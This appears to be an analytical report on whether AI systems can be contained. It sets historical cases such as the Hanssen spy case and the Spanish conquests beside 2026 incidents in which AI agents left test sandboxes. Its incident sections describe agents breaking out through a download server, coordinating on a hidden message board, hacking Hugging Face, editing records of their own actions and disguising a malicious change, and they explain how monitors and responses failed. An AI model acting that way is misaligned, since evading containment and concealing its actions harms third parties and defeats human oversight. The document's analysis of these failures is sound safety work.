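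Hanssen's skill did help him. He was unusually good with computers, hid his identity from his Russian handlers and knew how the FBI looked for spies. He once broke into his colleagues' computers, grew nervous, and reported the break-in himself as a demonstration of poor security, which management believed. But he also deposited the KGB's cash under his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that he escaped detection because of the FBI's failings, not because he was a "master spy".

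Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very high. He was a practised liar, but his behaviour fits the claim. He broke off contact in 1991, just as a new hunt for spies that he knew about was beginning.

The time until an alert, *d* in the notation of the race between escape and response, was about 21 years because nobody looked at the records. Regular audits would probably have caught him. They would not help against Vinge's strongly superhuman mind, because its guards would not understand what they saw.

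Like the record of computer break-ins, the case may understate the value of skill, since a more careful spy might never have been discovered. The case is better evidence of how organisations behave. In the 1990s the FBI's leaders rejected random lie-detector tests, largely because they worried about false positives. Six years after Hanssen's arrest, the inspector general still found the bureau vulnerable to spies among its own staff, according to Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest*.

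In 1999, Hanssen found the FBI's investigation of his spying in the database he was searching, and learned that the Bureau was pursuing the wrong man. Engineers who suspect an AI agent in a sandbox should likewise keep their notes where the agent can't read them.

### The two-person rule

Before Hanssen's arrest, the FBI trusted its employees to stay loyal. The US armed forces don't rely on loyalty alone to protect nuclear weapons. Under the *two-person rule*, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In Minuteman missile control centres, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate both.

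The rule doesn't require anyone to work out which officers are disloyal. A disloyal officer needs a disloyal partner, or must deceive, persuade or overpower a loyal one. In a sandbox, the rule could cover any change to the list of addresses that the agent may contact.

The capability gap matters because each person must be able to recognise a wrong action. Requiring two engineers to approve a software update adds no protection if neither can tell a harmful update from a harmless one.

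The rule is also burdensome. The armed forces can follow it because few people ever need to touch a nuclear weapon, but Hanssen's colleagues read secret files all day. The rule suits a small number of actions that would be hard to undo.

### Three conquests

In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo used three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that a small force can take over a large part of the world.

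| Commander | Own force | Opponent | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | About 500 men at first | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Local allies; smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 men | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Civil war; an epidemic; local allies |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 men | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies; better ships; support from Portugal |

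Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. He suggests that the Spaniards and Portuguese were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had practised. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports along the African coast.

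If that is right, a modest lead might be enough for an AI system to take over. It would not need godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion. One possibility in the essay is that AI systems advise one group of people in a conflict with others and gradually become the real rulers.

Kokotajlo argues that three such successes from one small region are unlikely to be luck, especially as he sees few failures. He knew of only two when he began writing, predicted a third, and then found Afonso. But a search for successful conquerors can miss those who failed. Pánfilo de Narváez had experience of conquest and the same kinds of weapons as Cortés. In 1528 he led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico.

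### What the historians dispute

Many historians now reject the question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, calls it misleading. According to Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and local people saw a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. The figures in Kokotajlo's essay are consistent with this. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army.

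Winning allies is a diplomatic skill, so this could support Kokotajlo's explanation. However, Dyck reports that Restall now thinks local leaders often formed the alliances for their own purposes. On that view, the people of Tlaxcala used Cortés against their Aztec enemies as much as he used them. The Spaniards still ended up ruling their allies, in breach of treaties they had signed, which is the part that worries Kokotajlo.

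The role of disease is harder to judge. According to a SuperSummary study guide, Restall lists epidemics first among five factors that together explain the outcome. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had seized the emperor and then been driven out, that it also killed his native allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. Even if disease had killed nine people in ten, the survivors would still have greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its leaders and its ability to organise an army, so its strength could fall by much more than its population.

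In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend attributes the Spanish conquest of Mexico mainly to technology, including ships, steel, horses and printing presses as well as guns. She argues that the Spaniards had better technology because farming based on protein-rich plants began much earlier in Eurasia than in Mexico, and she rejects any explanation based on intelligence. She also argues that the Aztecs recognised the technological gap immediately. The story that they took Cortés for a god appeared only later, she argues, and one of the first people to print it, in 1552, had never been to Mexico.

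Townsend's survey of the sources also weakens the case for Spanish cunning. Cortés's letters are the only surviving accounts that an eyewitness certainly wrote at the time, and she considers them full of political agendas. His expedition was illegal, so he had good reason to present lucky escapes as clever plans.

None of these writers thinks the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. There is better evidence that technology, experience, allies and disease explain the conquests, and three cases are too few to rule out luck. But experience is part of a capability gap, so the conquests are good evidence against the view that size alone protects a society from a slightly more capable opponent.

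The Spanish conquests are weaker evidence about containment, because nobody was confining Cortés. He could march inland and bargain with anyone he met. Pizarro's story is closer to an escape from a sandbox, because he needed to get near the Inca emperor, who let him come because he promised useful information and gifts. The prisoner in Vernor Vinge's thought experiment gets out in a similar way, by giving his captors helpful advice.

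### Wars that the larger side lost

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined 197 wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the stronger side's result because large powers have commitments elsewhere. He included only wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

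For example, in 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 in its forces. The ratio is

(194 × 2.5 / 2) / (19 × 0.256) ≈ 50.

The stronger side won just over 70% of these wars, but its success rate fell steadily, as figures from the French Defence Ministry's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013) show. The last column comes from the original article.

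| Period | Wars the stronger side won | Wars with mismatched strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 16% |
| From 1950 | 49% | 22% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the upsets to strategy. A side using a direct strategy attacks or resists the enemy's armed forces. A side using an indirect strategy targets the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla war if it is weak or attacks on civilians if it is strong. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, averaging nearly five years rather than less than three, and he argues that a great power expecting a quick victory tends to lose patience.

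Strategy explains less of the record than these percentages suggest. In the article's appendix, only 22 wars had mismatched strategies, and they account for 14 of the weaker side's roughly 50 successes in wars whose strategies he could classify. Mismatches also explain little of the rise in the weaker side's success rate over time. That rate rose by 39 percentage points, while mismatched wars became more common by about 16 points. If each mismatch raised the weaker side's chance of success from 24% to 63%, the increase in mismatched wars would explain only about 6 of the 39 points.

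The classification is also debatable. Arreguín-Toft describes the Vietnam War as mismatched in the article's text but lists it as matched in the appendix. He also counts stalemates as failures for the stronger side, which raises the weaker side's apparent success rate.

The larger problem with applying these figures to AI is that the measure of strength leaves out technology, training, organisation and leadership. The appendix counts the Second Opium War as a failure for the stronger side. Britain and France won that war, so the stronger side must have been China, with its much larger population. Some of the upsets are therefore victories for the side with better weapons and organisation. They are evidence that a larger side can lose to a more capable one, which is roughly the opposite of what a sceptic would want to show.

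By this measure, people would at first be the stronger side in a contest with an AI system. Arreguín-Toft's account of guerrilla war suggests how they might keep that advantage. Guerrillas need a safe place to hide and a population willing to supply them. An escaped agent would also need computers that nobody was watching, and somebody or something to pay for them. A sandbox tries to deny it both from the start, and denying it both would also be part of the response to an escape.

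### Employing someone who knows more

Economists study a less violent contest, in which one person hires another who knows more about the job. They call the employer the *principal* and the worker the *agent*. An agent who knows things the principal doesn't can often earn something extra, called an *agency rent*.

Suppose a homeowner wants a roof repaired. The roofer knows whether the job will cost £6,000 or £9,000, but the homeowner doesn't. To be sure the work gets done, the homeowner must offer £9,000. If the true cost is £6,000, the roofer keeps a rent of £3,000. A more intelligent roofer could not get more, because in this example the roofer can only accept or refuse the offer.

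The economist Robin Hanson applies this kind of reasoning to AI in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a response to Paul Christiano's scenario in which people gradually lose influence to AI systems they have put to work. Hanson points out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, which in effect makes them infinitely intelligent, and still find that agents gain only modest rents. Economists attribute agency problems to hidden information, noisy results and agents who can coordinate, among other things, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse for the principal. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be better off with less capable ministers.

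Carlier and Davidson (2020) reply in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the models describe different situations. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. A real roofer could copy the house keys, and a homeowner who had never thought of that might lose far more than £3,000. Models that leave out such actions can't show that the actions are unlikely.

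A commenter objected that real employers often don't know what their employees could do, so research on real employment should already reflect this. The economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted thought that adding such ignorance to a model teaches little, because the result follows almost directly from whichever harmful action the modeller includes.

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano about the scenario, and he said that it does not require unusually large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and later use the wealth and influence against people. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent can collect, but they don't cover how it uses what it collects.

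Stuart Armstrong argues in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on courts or rivals being able to restrain AI. Carlier and Davidson answer that people would stop using AI systems once they realised they could not enforce agreements with them, but this helps only if people realise it while they can still stop.

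English history has child monarchs who fit both sides of this dispute. Henry III became king at nine, in 1216, and his regent William Marshal defeated a French invasion and kept the throne for him. Edward V became king at twelve, in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken the throne. Both guardians were capable men dealing with a child, but they differed in what they wanted and in whether anyone could stop them.

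The principal-agent framework may be more useful for AI systems than these older models suggest. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) proposes using it to study language-model agents that pursue hidden goals. To test claim A, principal-agent models would need to include principals who are much less capable than their agents, and actions those principals had not foreseen.

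### The small gap between people

All these contests were between people, so the cognitive gap was small even where the difference in access, weapons or numbers was enormous. The widest cognitive gap was probably between the child kings and their guardians, and it narrowed every year. An auditor could have understood Hanssen's searches in an afternoon, and the Aztecs, on Townsend's account, understood what they were facing. Claim A predicts defeat by a strategy that nobody on the defending side can understand, and no defender in these cases lost that way. The cognitive gap between humans and chimpanzees is much wider, but that comparison mixes intelligence with culture.

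The defenders' failures are more informative than their successes, because a safeguard that fails against an opponent of ordinary human ability will probably also fail against a superintelligence unless someone repairs it.

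## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents they were testing had acted against computers or people outside the tests. These cases are the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether engineers can contain capable AI systems. They count as incidents rather than loss of control because people could still stop the agents. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

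### A real sandbox with a download server

OpenAI's sandbox was much like the hypothetical one with the download server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents could not access the internet directly, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. The server ran Artifactory, a commercial product made by JFrog, and many agents used the same login.

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent tries to attack a piece of software through a specific flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks.

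Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task can eventually only try cheating, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

### The warnings before the break-in

The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving each other notes on the download server, at first to ask for missing files. The OpenAI team that Green described as seeing the notes in late May had also noticed forbidden internet access.

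On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something was probing the internal network. The staff traced the probing to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The monitoring worked on 27 June, and the people who investigated the alert understood much of what they saw, but the response failed. Staff may have tolerated the behaviour because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

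The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. A second alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders discovered that agents had taken over the server. The responders shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials, started a rebuilt server with the known holes blocked, and reported the flaw to JFrog. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents had been cooperating through a message board, or why that mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents again got their packages from an Artifactory server.

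### Eleven days on the internet

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. OpenAI attributes the escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. The agents looked for material related to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might host some. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset.

Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, and by that afternoon agents were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. In total, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

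Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert that finally stopped the tests came on 19 July, when a security tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which the agents had moved on to. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials while searching files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

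These are the intervals that matter for the race between escape and response:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | First disclosure of Hugging Face's private data | 14 days |
| Agents back on the internet | First disclosure of Hugging Face's private data | 3 days |
| First disclosure of Hugging Face's private data | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | about 2 days |
| Agents back on the internet | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 11½ days |
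| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 5½ hours |

If *T* is the three days that the agents needed to get from the internet into Hugging Face, OpenAI's *d* was nearly four times as long. Its *r* on 19 July was short enough that the same response to the June alert would have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face was also too slow to prevent the theft, but it noticed the agents' activity within about two days, while OpenAI, whose sandbox they had left, missed it for more than a week. The agents were the same, so the difference came from what each company was watching and how visible the agents were in each place.

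The earlier suggestion to keep runs short and rebuild the sandbox between them requires that nothing an agent gains carries over, and OpenAI's environment did not meet that condition. On 19 July, agents built on a different unreleased model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator control of the download server. Habits also carried over. The research model behind most of the break-in had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI's later review found that training had rewarded this kind of unofficial cooperation.

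### What the agents were doing

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the main message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never joined in.

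About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, so the training may explain why most of the agents ran on the research model, but OpenAI could also have been running more copies of it.

The cooperation grew quickly. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the others. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined it, although agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. This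 fits Aguirre's expectation that copies of one system would easily form large groups. But the agents also duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because of a mistaken belief about how they would be graded. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they got their answers. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool this grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed just by handing in the answers.

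A group that could find flaws unknown to the software's own developers therefore spent days working around an obstacle that wasn't there.

The agents concealed some of their activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered the record of some of their own actions. The alterations the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about the automated grader, not human reviewers. At Hugging Face, one agent gave a malicious code change an innocuous description, and agents encrypted a stolen archive before uploading it. As a group, though, the agents were conspicuous. They crashed a server and set off several alarms, and OpenAI's staff recognised much of what they were looking at on 27 June. The eleven-day delay is therefore poor evidence for the mechanism that Carlsmith and Vinge worry about most, in which the guards cannot recognise what they are looking at.

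### The limits of the outside inquiry

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Their remit did not include assessing the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or response, or checking the claims in its technical report, which they did not see before it was published.

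OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version. The researchers say they noted in the text any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

The largest weakness is that there were too many transcripts for three people to read, a problem that anybody overseeing a large group of agents would face. There were about 1,300, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had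 misled them.

The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because the researchers could trace a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their explanation of why the agents acted is less certain, because it depends more on what the AI analysts selected for them to see.

### What OpenAI thinks would have changed the outcome

OpenAI makes several claims about how the incident would have gone with other safeguards in place. These claims are the report's most interesting evidence for anyone who thinks monitoring can outweigh an AI's skill, but only OpenAI vouches for them. It says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but doesn't say whether those findings included these claims.

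OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning, mainly on its internal coding agents, but had not applied them to these tests. The company says its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

This is plausible, because the agents stated very explicitly in their reasoning what they were doing. But OpenAI built up its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, and a detector will usually do well on the case it was designed around. The events of 27 June also showed that an alert does not guarantee a response.

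OpenAI now also expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Such a rule would have stopped the test on 27 June, because the alarm was real and the staff knew it. With a day's warning and a half-hour limit, *d* + *r* would have been well below *T*.

OpenAI's products wrap a model in instructions and software that encourage it to stay within bounds. OpenAI reports that when it repeated ExploitGym under those conditions, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments, which it calls preliminary. The models and their skills were the same, so if the figure holds up, the instructions and surrounding software had a very large effect on behaviour.

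A hundredfold reduction is less protection than it sounds when there are so many agents. If it had cut the number of willing attackers from 700 to 7, those seven might still have been enough, because one agent found the exposed credentials and one agent found the way into Hugging Face's servers. But most of the 700 joined something that others had already started, so with only seven willing agents the collective might never have formed. The factor of 100 applies to the behaviour of a typical agent, and nobody has measured how it changes the chance that a whole group breaks out.

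OpenAI also tested a product feature in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. According to preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. The filters that OpenAI had switched off would also have flagged the work as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the filters, but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The filters would also have interfered with the test, which was meant to find out what the models could do without them.

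### How Hugging Face used AI to investigate

Hugging Face's experience is a small test of Buterin's idea that defenders with their own AI can keep up. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company noticed the intrusion through a detection system that uses language models to separate real warnings from daily noise.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruders had done. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), its later reconstruction, covers 17,613 logged actions between 9 and 13 July. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 147 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents, which worked out what had happened within hours.

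Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but they refused to help because the log was full of real attack commands and their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download and run. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the model came from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

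During the attack, OpenAI's agents ran without their usual filters, while Hugging Face's investigators could not get past the filters on the models they were using. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model of their own before they need it, but says it is not arguing against filters.

The episode supports the view that a defender's AI can be useful even when it is weaker than the attacker's, assuming GLM-5.2 was weaker than OpenAI's unreleased model, which seems likely. But GLM-5.2 was only reading a log afterwards to work out what had happened, which is easier than recognising an attack in time to stop it. Hugging Face's live detection recognised the attack only after the agents had spent a weekend moving through its systems and copying private data. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

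### Anthropic's four incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. In one, Claude reached a company's production database. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and in the third it scanned about 9,000 targets, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). The three cases came from six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic checked, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026).

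Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude had access to the real internet without needing to break out. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment had been misconfigured and was connected. Claude then attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise.

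The misconfiguration doesn't fully excuse the models' behavior. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In an earlier statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A more careful system in the same environment might have stopped when the evidence no longer fit what it had been told, so in this case better alignment could have made up for a missing barrier.

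Nobody noticed any of this when it happened. The first search also missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had gone undetected for about seven months, longer than the median of 122 days that Mandiant reports for espionage.

Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This suggests such incidents were rare, though one version of Claude was checking the work of other versions. It is weaker evidence that monitoring works, because the search took place months after the incidents, too late to stop them.

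### The UK government's tests, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what the most advanced models can do, intentionally gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off. The agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without approval.

The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 unauthorized actions in 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that these came from 10 of the attempts and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. All 19 actions failed, and the institute knows of no harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute nevertheless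 saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe.

AISI's rate was about 8% (ten attempts out of 122), and Anthropic's was about one in 23,500 (six runs out of 141,006). This roughly 2,000-fold difference does not show that AISI's agents behaved that much worse, because AISI included actions that failed, while Anthropic counted only cases in which Claude got into somebody's system. AISI's agents also all had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total consists of runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained it.

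These tests began four days after OpenAI's disclosure, when anyone running hacking tests had good reason to check carefully what their agents could reach.

Meta and Google have also confirmed cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Knowing only that a model got into a company's systems isn't enough to tell which of the five factors failed, so the comparison below leaves out the Meta and Google cases.

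### The incidents side by side

Hugging Face has its own row in the table because it was a separate defender facing the same agents as OpenAI.

| Defender | Capability gap | Access | Barriers | Monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wide at finding software flaws; agents misjudged how the test was graded | A shared download server | No direct internet; flaws in the server undid this | Repeated warnings from May; nothing reading the agents' reasoning | Tests continued in June, resumed after partial repairs in July, stopped on 19 July |
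| Hugging Face | Narrower, because the company had AI of its own | A public platform, plus users' exposed credentials | Flaws in the software that processes datasets | AI-assisted alerts | Cut the agents off after about two days |
| Anthropic and its testing partner | Made no difference to getting online | The open internet, by mistake | The isolation that everyone assumed did not exist | None that worked at the time; later searches found the cases | Weeks to months late |
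| AISI | Made no difference to getting online | The open internet, on purpose | None between the agents and the internet | The institute identified the actions itself | Public report a week after the tests |

The table includes no incident in which a well-built sandbox was closely monitored. The incidents therefore don't test a strong agent against strong containment, and they provide only limited evidence about claim A. They do provide evidence about how much the other factors matter at today's gap, and experts have drawn opposite lessons from them.

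### What took skill and what took an open door

In Anthropic's tests, a much weaker agent would also have been on the internet from its first minute, as Claude was. The January case is close to a real example, since it involved an early version of a model that Anthropic has since surpassed. Claude needed some hacking ability for what it did online, but an ordinary programmer could scan thousands of addresses or publish a package. At AISI, too, getting online took no skill.

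A weaker agent would probably have stayed inside OpenAI's sandbox, because the way out led through flaws that even the server's maker did not know about. The strongest sign of skill is that agents escaped through another hole within about two days of OpenAI closing the ones it had found, on 5 and 6 July. Another sign is that agents went from one of Hugging Face's servers to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

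Even so, poor security and oversight helped the agents at nearly every stage. The 14 users' credentials were publicly exposed. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another all used the same server, which let one agent's discovery spread to the rest. The impossible tasks gave them a reason to look for a way out, and the staff who saw them doing so on 27 June let them continue. If any one of these factors had been absent, the attack might have been much smaller or never have happened, even with equally capable agents.

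The skilled steps were also ones that people can carry out and understand. Human hackers find unknown flaws and work their way through company networks, as Stuxnet's creators did. The agents' advantage was their speed and numbers. Investigators could later reconstruct the route in detail, which one would not expect with Vinge's strongly superhuman mind.

After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI blocked particular flaws but kept the download server, and the fix lasted about two days. After 19 July, it cut the sandboxes off from the server and started by blocking all their outbound connections. A clever agent can get around the first kind of repair by finding one more flaw. To get around the second, it needs another channel, and the engineers can count the channels that are left. The drawback is that the agents lose the server, which OpenAI had given them so that they could install software and do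 their work.

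## What experts say is preventing loss of control now

None of the AI incidents of 2026 ended in loss of control, and experts disagree about why. According to Claim B, only the limited ability of AI systems prevents loss of control today. Other experts also credit safeguards, or the fact that the agents' behaviour wasn't aimed at anything as ambitious as escaping human control.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

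Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had rated it "very low" six months earlier. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the report for METR in October, and their best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm.

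They had much less faith in the rest of Anthropic's case. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not check the company's claims against its records. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

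Anthropic's own argument also depends heavily on its models' lack of strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. In its report, Anthropic rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had a severe misalignment that the company had missed and that affected the model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic also concedes that its models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and might change suddenly as models get larger.

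### What this implies as models improve

If a catastrophe requires a misalignment that the developer has missed, a model capable enough to act on it unnoticed, and safeguards that fail, the overall risk is the product of the three probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Missed misalignment | Enough ability | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
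|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Much more capable | 10% | 80% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Much more capable, and harder to guard | 10% | 80% | 60% | 4.8% |

The limited model is safe mostly because of the 2%. Without that protection, the risk is forty times higher, even if alignment and safeguards are as good as before. To get back to 0.06%, the developer would have to make the combined probability of the other two failures forty times lower. It would also need evidence that it had done so, and METR already criticizes Anthropic's evidence about alignment as too weak.

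A finding of low risk on these grounds therefore applies only to the models that the reviewers considered. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's case on a related danger, that AI will speed up its own improvement by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, but it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It relied instead on other signs that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

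By November, METR was less comfortable. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The commentary on the August report adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of models' ability to automate R&D have *saturated*, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. This is a serious problem for a developer whose safety case depends on its models being weak, because it needs tests that will show when they no longer are.

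### Neglected precautions

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, security practitioners mostly blame the 2026 incidents on companies that skipped basic precautions, and they do not think AI reached a new milestone in hacking. Much of the technology industry outside AI also blames negligence.

Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation for its own incidents. According to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, the company told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's complaint and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. By September, Anthropic had judged its models' behaviour misaligned.

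OpenAI's security researchers say the Hugging Face break-in was something new. At the Black Hat security conference in August, one of them, Eric Wallace, called it "a watershed moment for computer security" because fully automated attacks had become real, as SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026) reports. Wallace may well be right, but OpenAI had an interest in stressing the agents' skill because the competing explanation was its own carelessness.

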